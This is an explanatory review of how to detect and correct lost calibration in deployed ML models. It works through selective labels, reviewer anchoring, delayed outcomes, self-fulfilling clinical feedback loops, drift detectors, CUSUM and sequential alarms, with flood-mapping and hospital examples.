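The design probably exaggerates how fragile trust is. The paper calls the AI's normal behaviour calibrated, but the AI was right 70% of the time with an average confidence of about 57%, so by the usual definition it was underconfident by 13 points. In normal operation, every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so people using a simple cut-off would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The five errors were the first exceptions to this pattern. People used to a model that sometimes makes confident mistakes might react less. The AI also recovered immediately, which made continued caution a mistake, though the same caution would have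 protected people if the drift had lasted.

Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to read consistently wrong confidence, but their AI did not change partway through a session, so the experiment does not test recovery from a sudden failure. In both experiments, people saw the correct result after every answer. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who rarely see the correct result judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. An analyst who does this will miss drift that affects only the hard tiles, and she will trust the model more if it makes the same mistakes she does on tiles where she feels sure.

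### The person as a source of drift

People's trust and effort change as they use a model. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reported that trust depends on both the accuracy people hear about and the accuracy they observe, so trust can change in the six months after launch even if the model stays the same. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall but put in less effort when those predictions were confident. An overconfident model could therefore lead people to check less carefully in the cases where checking is needed.

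There is little evidence on how this develops over months. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, only 11 observed people beyond a single episode, only seven covered people and AI adapting to each other, and only ten modelled uncertainty about the person.

Changes in the person affect calibration because her corrections are the record of whether the model was right. Suppose the flood analyst reviews 200 tiles that the model labeled with 70% confidence, and 140 of the labels are right. At first she finds all 60 errors, and the record correctly shows 70% accuracy. Six months later, she has come to trust the model, and in a similar batch she confirms 20 of the 60 wrong labels without looking closely. The record now shows 160 right labels, or 80% accuracy, although neither the model nor the images have changed. A system that recalibrated from this record would raise the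 confidence on such tiles to 80%, which is no longer below her cut-off for review, and all 60 errors in a batch like this would go into the map unchecked.

Distrust has the opposite effect. If a run of confident errors leads the analyst to overrule correct labels, the record will contain more mistakes than the model made. Recalibration would then lower the model's confidence and send her more tiles to check. Online methods that adjust to each new correction would respond to a rise or fall in her trust as if the model had drifted, unless the team has an independent check on her answers.

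## Collecting reliable feedback from the human partner

Every method that adjusts confidence during use needs a record of when the model was right. In most teams that record is the human partner's corrections, and recalibrating from a bad record can make the confidence worse even as the measured gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists capturing human-AI feedback loops among the field's unsolved problems. The quality of the record depends on the analyst's attention, which can fade, and also on which cases she opens, what she sees first, when the correct answer becomes known, and what people do in the meantime.

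### Checking only the doubtful cases

Suppose the flood model labels 800 tiles with 90% confidence and 200 with 60%, and the analyst checks only the 200. Conditions change, and accuracy on the 800 falls to 70%, so they contain 240 errors instead of the 80 that the confidence implies. Accuracy on the other 200 stays at 60%, so she finds 120 correct labels and measures no gap between confidence and accuracy. Over the whole batch, however, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 68%.

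Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when someone's earlier decision determines which answers become known. Many teams create this problem on purpose to save time. For instance, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, describes annotation systems in which a second model sends low-confidence labels to people, and it recommends a division of labour like this.

The analyst can fill this gap by also auditing a random 5% of the 800 tiles, which adds 40 checks. At 90% confidence, 36 should be correct, but she can expect to find only 28. If the confidence were right, the standard error of that count would be about 1.9, so the shortfall is about four standard errors. An alarm set to go off at eight or more errors would catch this drop about 94% of the time and give a false alarm in about 4% of batches. Forty tiles are too few to reveal small changes. A fall to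 85% would lower the expected count by only two, which is well within chance variation.

She then has to combine the two sets of checks properly. Simply pooling the 240 tiles gives an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 62%, a gap of 3 points when the true one is 16. The remedy is to weight each checked case by one over its chance of being checked. An audited tile had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts 20 times, and a low-confidence tile counts once:

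$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{20 \times 28 + 1 \times 120}{20 \times 40 + 1 \times 200} = 0.68$$

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, since one extra mistake among the audited tiles now moves the overall accuracy by two points. Weighting also cannot work without the audit, because high-confidence tiles would have no chance of being checked and no weight can make up for that. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this is the usual situation, and that cases people find very easy to decide one way may never appear in the labelled data.

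*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) shows which measures each kind of selection distorts. The researchers simulated 10,000 cases with a perfectly calibrated model that was right 75% of the time. Measured accuracy was 63% when harder cases were more likely to have a known answer, and 85% when easier cases were. Calibration at each confidence level stayed correct, though it was noisier where few answers were known. But when the chance of knowing the answer depended on the answer itself, the calibration plot was wrong too, and the perfectly calibrated model appeared to overestimate or underestimate risk. A team that learns about errors from complaints has this worse problem, since nobody reports correct tiles. Weighting corrected every measure in the simulations, where the researchers knew the selection probabilities exactly.

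Corbin and colleagues also simulated a deployment using real hospital records. Three models predicted laboratory test results, and an alert advised doctors not to order a test whose result was nearly certain. If doctors comply, the most predictable tests are never done, and the recorded results skew toward hard cases. This made the models' measured ability to rank cases as much as 20% lower than its real value, an error that could lead a hospital to scrap a working tool. To correct it, they withheld a random share of the alerts, 5% in one set of simulations, and gave those cases more weight to make up for the missing ones. This recovered the real value, though the estimates were noisier when fewer alerts were withheld. They excluded cases in which a doctor saw an alert and ordered the test anyway, because the doctor may have had reasons that were not in the record.

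Such hidden reasons can make an estimate misleading as well as imprecise. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among examined patients, the models ranked who would need a stent or bypass fairly well, scoring 0.740–0.770, where 0.5 is chance. Among unexamined patients, they scored 0.381–0.478 at predicting major cardiovascular events within 30 days, so the patients they ranked as safer tended to have more events.

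This is probably because a doctor who sees a normal ECG orders the examination only if something else worries her, such as the patient's symptoms. Normal-looking ECGs in the training data therefore often belonged to sick people, and the models learned to treat them as a warning sign. The two groups were scored on different outcomes, but models trained on heart attacks, which tend to be more visible on an ECG, scored 0.680–0.709 on the same untested patients, so the events were predictable. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights based on the true selection probabilities prevented the reversal, but weights based only on the model's inputs did not. The flood analyst has the same problem if she opens tiles on a hunch, perhaps because she knows that a river burst its banks nearby. Those checks are useful for the map, but she should log them separately from the audit, in which the software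 chooses tiles with known probabilities.

### Seeing the model's answer first

A random audit does not help with tiles that the analyst opens and then wrongly approves. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the reviewer accepts a share $m$ of its wrong answers, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,m$$

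If the model is 70% accurate and the reviewer accepts 30% of its wrong answers, the recorded accuracy is 79%. At 90% confidence, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is then 11 points instead of 20. In the audit of 40 tiles, the analyst would record about 32 correct labels instead of 28, and the shortfall would shrink from about four standard errors to a little over two. The inflation is larger when the model is less accurate, since the same reviewer would add only 3 points at 90% accuracy, compared with 9 at 70%.

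A team that knows $m$ can reverse the formula, and it can estimate $m$ by secretly including tiles whose labels it already knows to be wrong. But $m$ changes with the reviewer's trust in the model, so the estimate goes out of date. $m$ can also be much larger than 30%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest.

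Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how anchoring affects a model's apparent performance. Their 410 annotators tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and a tag counted if three of five annotators applied it. GPT-4's average F1 (out of 1) was 0.47 when scored against tags from people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 when scored against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. Using five annotators did not prevent this effect. All five applied only 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but up to 38% when they saw its suggestions, so a team that took agreement as a sign of quality would have had more confidence in the worse data. Some of the change may be real improvement, if the suggestions reminded people of tags they had missed. The task was also subjective and the annotators were not experts,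 so the effect may be smaller for water and land.

The effort of making a correction also affects the feedback people give. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions, and bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If the flood analyst can confirm a tile with one click but has to redraw a boundary to reject it, her feedback will be biased towards "correct". Letting her mark a tile as wrong now and fix it later would separate her judgement of the tile from the work of correcting it.

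The most direct remedy is to record the person's answer before showing the model's. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested this with 51 Hungarian secondary-school students, who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the sessions with AI, each student gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The first diagnoses were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in a separate session without AI, so they were a fair record of independent judgement. After seeing the AI's answer, students changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones, judged by the dataset's public labels.

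The drawback is that the person does the whole task herself, which removes most of the reason for having a model. This is practical for the flood analyst if she does it only for the 40 audited tiles, which would take 20 minutes at half a minute each. The software should mix these tiles in with her other work, or she may be unusually careful on them. Extra care gives a better measure of the model, but not of how many errors she normally lets through.

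### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Independent mistakes have the opposite effect and make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the analyst labels tiles without seeing the model's answer and gets 10% of them wrong at random. A model with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy will then agree with her on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of tiles. The model is calibrated but appears overconfident by 9 points, so recalibrating it from her answers would wrongly lower its confidence.

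Workload affects both kinds of error. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) asked 18 volunteers to teach a classifier to tell cats from dogs. Participants saw one, three, six or nine images at once and had four seconds to label them all (the instructions to participants gave the limit as three seconds). The classifier began from a cold start and learned as participants labelled images. Once it could make predictions, the software preselected the classifier's guess for each image, and the participant could change it.

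In a study by Tegen and colleagues, participants' labels were fairly accurate with one or three images at a time, less accurate with six, and worse still with nine. The researchers also ran the same sequences with a simulated user who never made mistakes, as most research on interactive learning does. The classifiers did about as well with real people as with the simulated user when there were one or three images, but clearly worse with real people when there were nine. A method tested only on simulated users may therefore perform worse than expected in a busy control room.

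The interface made this worse by storing the classifier's untouched guesses as human labels. With nine images and four seconds, the person must have left many guesses untouched because she did not get to them, yet the classifier trained on them as if she had agreed. Recording "confirmed" and "not answered" separately takes one extra click per image and avoids training the model on its own output.

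In half of the sessions, the software showed participants only the images the classifier was uncertain about, on average 62% of all images. This kept the trained classifier's quality roughly steady as the workload grew, whereas quality declined when participants saw every image. However, the filtering also made the classifier look considerably less accurate than it was, because it was right on 64% of the images participants saw and 85% of those they did not.

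A second reviewer can catch mistakes if she works independently. Two people who each mislabel 10% of tiles at random will agree on 82% of them, and only about 1% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. The team must label every tile twice and get a third opinion on the remaining 18%. In practice, the same hazy tiles confuse everyone, so reviewers make some of the same mistakes and their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

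On some tasks, experts agree so little that we can't assume there is one correct answer. Baltay and colleagues had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the knee X-rays without seeing each other's grades, the public labels or the AI's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether arthritis was present. After discussion, the three readers graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate.

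The panel's review changed the study's conclusions. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% by the public labels. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The AI was right on 70% of all 50 images by the public labels and on 78% of the clear 27 by the panel's. If it had reported 75% confidence, it would have looked overconfident by the public labels and underconfident by the panel's. With agreement this low, the panel's labels are not obviously more reliable than the public ones. A team in this position should let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and report the calibration gap with and without those cases.

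Other disagreements reflect the user's preferences rather than mistakes. In the Naval Research Laboratory's curve-marking task, the user's own mark counts as the truth, so a second reviewer with different preferences would add nothing useful. The team can still check her consistency by showing her some cases twice. If she contradicts herself on a tenth of the repeats, that part of her disagreement with the model is noise. Keeping a separate record for each person also keeps the team from mistaking a change of staff for a fault in the model.

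### Outcomes that arrive late

Some predictions can later be checked against outcomes that do not depend on the reviewer. For example, surveyors visit some of the flooded fields, or a patient predicted to return to hospital either does or does not. These outcomes are free of anchoring, so they can be used to measure how accurate the reviewer's corrections are. They are usually expensive to collect, cover a limited number of cases, and arrive weeks or months after the prediction.

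Outcomes that arrive early are a biased sample. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of readmission within 30 days, and 200 of them will return. By day 10, 100 have returned, and the other 900 can't yet be recorded as a "no" because they still have 20 days to go. Scoring only the known outcomes gives a readmission rate of 100%, and counting everyone else as a "no" gives 10%, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The hospital has to wait until every patient discharged on a given date has had the full 30 days, then score them together. Its newest usable figures are therefore always a month old, and until they arrive it can only watch for indirect signs of trouble.

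Some outcomes never reach the team. Corbin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within a year. If a patient has no further contact with the hospital, its records may not show whether he is alive. Leaving such patients out will make the model look better than it is if it works best on people who visit often. Linking the records to an outside source, such as a death register, recovers many of the missing outcomes. Whatever the source, the team needs to save each confidence score and the model version at the time of the prediction, since a later version might give the same case a different score.

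### Predictions that change the outcome

Labelling a tile does not change whether it is under water, but if a pumping crew acts on the map, the field may be dry by the time the surveyor arrives. This is normal in medicine, because doctors use predictions to prevent the outcomes the model predicts.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Alerted by the model, doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the episodes. The record shows 20 episodes where the model predicted 40, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 20 percentage points. A system that recalibrates from this record will predict a 20% risk for the next 100 similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, they will treat none of these patients, and 40 will develop dangerously low blood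 pressure.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this kind of model a victim of its own success. They also describe the opposite loop, using an illustrative model that helps decide who is offered ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model estimates that stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining on these deaths, the model estimates their chance at zero. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital can't learn this from the data, because no such patient has received the treatment.

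Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of such effects by simulating deployments in intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9–39% of its specificity (its ability to recognise patients who would survive) after one retraining on data that its own use had altered. When two models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%, so a team that introduces a second model can make the record for the first less reliable.

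One way to repair the record is to estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for patients who triggered an alert:

$$P(\text{event without the model} \mid \text{alert}) = P(\text{event} \mid \text{alert}) - \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{P(\text{alert})}$$

Here CE is the change the model causes in the event rate across all patients. If the 100 alerts above came from 1,000 patients, the model prevented 20 events in 1,000, so CE is −0.02. The corrected rate is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 40%, which matches the prediction. Patients without an alert need no correction, as long as the model influences doctors only through alerts. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth, while the uncorrected share of alerts that proved right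 was off by about 65%. CE is hard to estimate because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, often for reasons missing from the data, and no test can confirm that an analysis has accounted for all of those reasons.

Randomly withholding the model's output avoids that assumption. In Corbin and colleagues' laboratory example, the worst result of a missing alert was usually an unnecessary blood test, but a missing alert could do much more harm to a patient about to go into shock. Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical objection to withholding output grows once doctors rely on the tool. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or units to work with or without the model. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and treatments may have changed.

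The self-fulfilling loop is harder to notice because the model's measured performance may stay good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can rank patients as well after deployment as before and still do harm, and that a worse ranking can be a sign that the model is helping. A team therefore cannot decide from outcomes alone whether to trust the model more or less. It also has to record which treatment each patient received and whether the prediction prompted it.

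When treatment has made an outcome unknowable, some researchers ask experts what would have happened without it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe, and scores them separately from patients with known outcomes. The separation is sensible because an expert's guess, like any other correction, can be anchored or mistaken, and there will be no later outcome to check it against.

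## Detecting lost calibration during use

Teams can audit whether a model's confidence still matches its correctness, but only once they have reliable answers to compare against. Inputs and confidence scores are available immediately for every case, so teams often monitor those instead. However, calibration, inputs and confidence scores can each change while the other two stay the same. Snow may change how the flood images look while the model stays calibrated, and concept drift, such as a new official definition of "water", can ruin calibration without changing the images or the confidence scores.

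### Changes in the inputs

An input drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference sample. Many detectors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two samples' cumulative distributions for one feature, such as tile brightness. The test then computes how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A team that tests dozens of features will see some large differences by chance, so it may apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features.

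Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on intensive-care patients from two real hospitals. Their paper, *AEGIS*, presents a framework for deciding whether an updated medical model may replace the one in use. Their drift score is the share of the 34 features that differ significantly from the reference, and a score of 0.30 calls for closer monitoring. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from the reference hospital and 100 from the other.

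| Patients per batch | Average drift score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row. The score rises because smaller differences become significant in a larger batch, so whether it crosses a fixed threshold depends on the amount of data as well as the drift. At 100 patients, the scores already separated the two hospitals' batches perfectly, so a lower threshold would have caught the change with a fifth of the data. No batch from the reference hospital reached 0.30 at any size, though 100 batches without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

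Even a reliable detector cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict which of them will leave. The shop's own advertising brings in younger customers, which changes the inputs but leaves the model valid. Then a competitor's campaign draws young customers away, which changes both their page visits and the relation between visits and leaving. The detector goes off both times, and the engineer on call may know too little about the business to tell the two events apart.

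Leest and colleagues propose asking the people who do know. Experts describe possible events in advance, including how each would shift the inputs, whether it would invalidate the model, how long it would last and what to do about it. An expert might expect an advertising campaign to bring the average customer age to 18, give or take 1. When the detector goes off, the software weighs each scenario $M$ against the recent data $D$:

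$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(M)\,P(D \mid M)$$

The software compares each scenario with a reference model of the training data. The comparison gives a ratio, called the Bayes factor, that measures how much better the scenario explains the new data than the reference model does. The software then either shows the engineer the scenarios with their Bayes factors or triggers the planned response if the best match is strong enough.

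Experts help the method by admitting doubt. If the recent average age is 22, with a standard error of 1, that average is about 11 times more likely under an estimate of "18, give or take 5" than under "18, give or take 1". Leest and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated scenarios, where inaccurate estimates still identified the right scenario if the expert had marked them as uncertain. The method cannot recognise an event that nobody described, and it does nothing until the inputs change. A match with a described event suggests that the correct answers have probably changed too, but the team still has to confirm this by auditing.

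### Changes in the confidence scores

The same tests work on the model's confidence. Banks and payment companies often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bins and compares each bin's recent share $q_b$ with its reference share $r_b$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-r_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{r_b}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews flood tiles whose confidence falls below a cut-off, and the share of those tiles rises from 20% to 40%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.196, just under the common alert level of 0.2. The analyst's workload has doubled, so she would have noticed the change without the index. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that this alert level is a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

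When a model's confidence falls, the tiles may have become harder, in which case the lower confidence is appropriate, or the model may have become underconfident about tiles it still gets right. Comparing its predictions with those of other models can help distinguish the two. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an ensemble that assesses the uncertainty of a radiology model's predictions about brain bleeds. But models trained on similar data may all make the same new mistake, so their agreement can be misleading.

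### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence is also an estimate of its accuracy:

$$\hat a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

This is the idea behind confidence-based performance estimation, which the open-source tool NannyML offers. The method can also estimate other measures. For example, if a fraud model flags 100 payments and gives each an 80% chance of being fraud, the team should expect about 80 frauds and 20 false alarms.

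The estimate is useful when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the flood model has 95% confidence on 800 easy tiles and 70% on 200 hard ones, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Haze then raises the number of hard tiles to 500 of the 1,000, and the estimate falls to 82.5%. If the model is calibrated on both kinds of tile, the new estimate is right, and the team has it without making any corrections. If the model is only 40% accurate on hard tiles, as in the earlier example of a map with blank tiles, true accuracy is 67.5%, so the estimate is still 15 points too high after falling.

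The estimate fails completely under concept drift. In the example of the bank that lowered its threshold for suspicious transactions, suppose the model was 98% accurate with 98% confidence before the change, and a tenth of payments fall between the old and new thresholds. The new rule reduces accuracy to about 88%, but the model's confidence does not change, so the estimate stays at 98%.

The method also can never test calibration, because it uses average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, so the estimated calibration gap is always zero. Solozobov calls this a circularity, with estimates that are least reliable when the team most needs them and usually too optimistic. Some versions relax the assumption and require only that the change be gradual, but a bank's new threshold takes effect overnight.

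### Monitoring while outcomes are delayed

Fraud and loan defaults can take months to come to light. Solozobov sorts the signals available in the meantime into seven kinds.

| Signal | What the team watches | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | The model's outputs | New correct answers for the same inputs |
| Feature drift | The inputs | The same, and it also reacts to harmless changes |
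| Uncertainty | Confidence and related measures | Abrupt changes that leave the model confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Several models on the same cases | Changes that affect all the models alike |
| Operations | Reviews, complaints, overrides | Effects of staffing, season or policy; arrives days or weeks late |
| Early outcomes | Results so far, extrapolated | Changes in how quickly people report problems |
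| Substitute labels | Rules or outside alerts used as answers | Errors in the substitute, which fraudsters may exploit |

He tested the score, feature and uncertainty signals on 590,540 online transactions covering 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then ran the monitor on five more 30-day windows with artificial drift. The monitor flagged all five windows when noise distorted three of the inputs, and all five when he also altered some of the labels. It flagged none when he changed only the labels, reducing the share marked as fraud from 3.6% to 0.2%.

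That last result was inevitable, because the model and its inputs were the same as in the undisturbed run. The perfect record on noisy inputs is also less impressive than it sounds, because the noise that the monitor flagged in the first window had done no measurable harm. The model's F1 in that window was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

Solozobov also scores how good the team's evidence still is, based on the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of those outcomes, the model's reliability, and how well the reference data represent current cases. In a simulation without drift, the score fell below the minimum of 0.5 after about a month. That timing depends on his chosen rate of decay and on a deliberately weak model, so other teams would need their own settings. Still, it seems right that a calibration check from three months ago should count for less than one from last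 week, even if no alarm has gone off since.

### A cumulative alarm from audited cases

A direct check on calibration needs correct answers, which for high-confidence tiles come from the random audit. Waiting for a full window of audits wastes time if the model has become much worse. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates after every audited case:

1. Take correctness minus confidence, $y_i-p_i$. At 90% confidence this is +0.10 for a right answer and −0.90 for a wrong one.
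2. Reverse the sign, so that a shortfall counts as positive, and subtract an allowance $k$ for small gaps. With $k=0.05$, a right answer contributes −0.15 and a wrong one +0.85.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Otherwise, a long good spell would build up credit that hides later errors.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level $h$, here 3.

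In symbols, the total after case $i$ is

$$S_i=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{i-1}+(p_i-y_i)-k\bigr)$$

Suppose the analyst's next nine audits are wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong. The total goes 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 1.40, 2.25, 2.10, 2.95, 2.80, 3.65, and the alarm goes off at the ninth audit. Starting from a total of zero, four errors in six audited tiles are enough to set off the alarm, as are five in 13 or six in 20.

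If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the average shortfall is 0.20 per case. After the allowance is subtracted, the total rises by an average of 0.15 per case and reaches 3 after about 20 audited cases. At a 5% audit rate, 20 audits correspond to 400 decisions, or half of the 800 high-confidence tiles in one of the analyst's batches. Those 400 tiles contain about 120 errors, compared with the 40 implied by the model's confidence, and nearly all of the errors are already in the map.

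A standard approximation for the average number of cases between false alarms treats the steps as normally distributed:

$$\frac{e^{2\delta b}-2\delta b-1}{2\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{k}{\sigma},\quad b=\frac{h}{\sigma}+1.166$$

For a calibrated model at 90% confidence, the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.3, and the formula gives about 660 audited cases between false alarms. This is too optimistic because each correct prediction lowers the running total by only 0.15, while each error raises it by 0.85, so a few unlucky errors can reach the alarm level faster than a normal distribution would suggest. Using these actual steps gives about 350 cases. With 40 audits per batch, the analyst can therefore expect a false alarm roughly every nine batches, not every 16 or 17. Raising $h$ to 4 would lengthen the interval to more than 900 audited cases and the delay to about 27.

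Even with the allowance, a model that is overconfident by exactly 5 points will set off this alarm about once every 90 audited cases, so a team that can accept a 5-point gap should set $k$ higher. The settings also depend on the confidence level. At 60% confidence, outcomes vary more, and the same $k$ and $h$ would produce a false alarm after fewer than 100 audited cases even with perfect calibration. The analyst therefore needs separate totals, with their own alarm levels, for tiles above and below her cut-off. To detect underconfidence, she needs another total that uses $y_i-p_i$ instead. It reacts slowly at 90% confidence, because it rises by only 0.05 per case even if the model is never wrong.

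Anchoring also delays the alarm. If the analyst approves 30% of the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example, the alarm takes nearly 40 audited cases to go off instead of 20.

### Checking as often as the team likes

Daily tests at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year for a perfectly calibrated model. The cumulative sum avoids this by fixing the average time between false alarms, but a long enough run will always produce one. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks and whenever it stops.

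One way to build such a test is to bet against the model's calibration. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each audited case, multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda\,(p_i-y_i)$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, must be set before the outcome is known. If the model is calibrated, $p_i-y_i$ averages zero, so the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the team can check after every tile for years without the total risk of a false alarm exceeding that limit.

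At 90% confidence, a $\lambda$ of 2.22 multiplies the stake by 3 after a wrong answer and by 0.78 after a right one. If accuracy is 70% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 audited cases, much like the cumulative sum. If accuracy falls only after 100 cases of good calibration, the stake has by then shrunk to roughly a hundred-thousandth of its starting value, and the alarm takes about another 95 cases. To shorten this delay, the team can divide the stake into 100 parts and start a new bet with one part each week. The bet that begins when the drift does must grow 2,000-fold, which takes about 50 cases. The 5% limit still covers the whole period, but this guarantee more than doubles the delay compared with the cumulative sum.

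The guarantee requires each answer's chance of being right to equal its confidence even when the team knows the earlier outcomes. Clustered mistakes, such as those from one hazy image, violate this. Which alarm to use depends on what a false one costs. If it costs the analyst an hour of extra checking, the cumulative sum's speed is probably worth more. If it takes a hospital's model out of service, the stricter limit may be worth the wait. (Solozobov reviews tests of this family but used fixed thresholds in his own experiment, and he names the sequential version as the main next step.)

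### After an alarm

Many organisations have no plan for when a monitor detects an anomaly. According to Rao and colleagues, participants at workshops for NIST's report on monitoring were unsure what should happen next and who is responsible for fixing the anomaly.

The flood team should first check more tiles, because errors keep entering the map while it investigates. Opening all 800 high-confidence tiles in a batch would take nearly seven hours at half a minute each, so the analyst might start with the regions where mistakes matter most. She should also audit a new random sample. Alarms tend to go off when errors happen to bunch together, so the cases that set off the alarm exaggerate the problem. Checking 100 new tiles would take 50 minutes and give an estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

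The right response then depends on the cause.

| What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewer mistakes or a software fault | Fix the fault and restart the total |
| Confidence is too high but still ranks the tiles well | Recalibrate |
| Confidence no longer separates right from wrong, or the correct labels have changed | Retrain on recent corrections |
| Errors are confined to one region, sensor or label | Restrict the model to other cases |
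| Errors are costly and the cause is unknown | Stop using unchecked answers |

The choice of response also depends on how long the change will last. Leest and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the model when a known condition recurs, and switching temporarily to a simpler model when the disturbance will be short. Retraining for a two-week disturbance could leave the team with a model suited to conditions that have already passed.

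### AEGIS as a worked example

Retraining raises a further problem, because the new model may be worse than the old one. AEGIS, which researchers mainly at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet developed for medical AI, treats this as two separate decisions: whether the new model is good enough to release, and whether the model already in use is still safe. It tests each new model on a fixed benchmark that never enters training, and it tests the current model on the newest batch of patients. In the demonstration on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the rules for a new model apply in this order:

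1. Reject it if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
3. Approve it with closer monitoring if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or if a check on fairness or explainability fails.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

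A separate alarm for the current model goes off if its performance on the new batch is below a minimum or too far below its benchmark result, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The worst outcome is an alarm when the new model has also been rejected, because the team then has no safe model.

Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds on records from 20,336 patients. The first six used data from a single hospital and ended in approval. The researchers designed the other five to test the software's rules. Data from a second hospital's patients produced a drift score of 0.41 and led to conditional approval. Contaminated training data lowered sensitivity to 0.702, compared with 0.723 for the first model, and led to clinical review. A batch of 25,000 corrupted records lowered sensitivity to 0.428 and led to a rejection and an alarm. These rounds show that the software follows its rules, but not how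 well the rules would catch unplanned drift.

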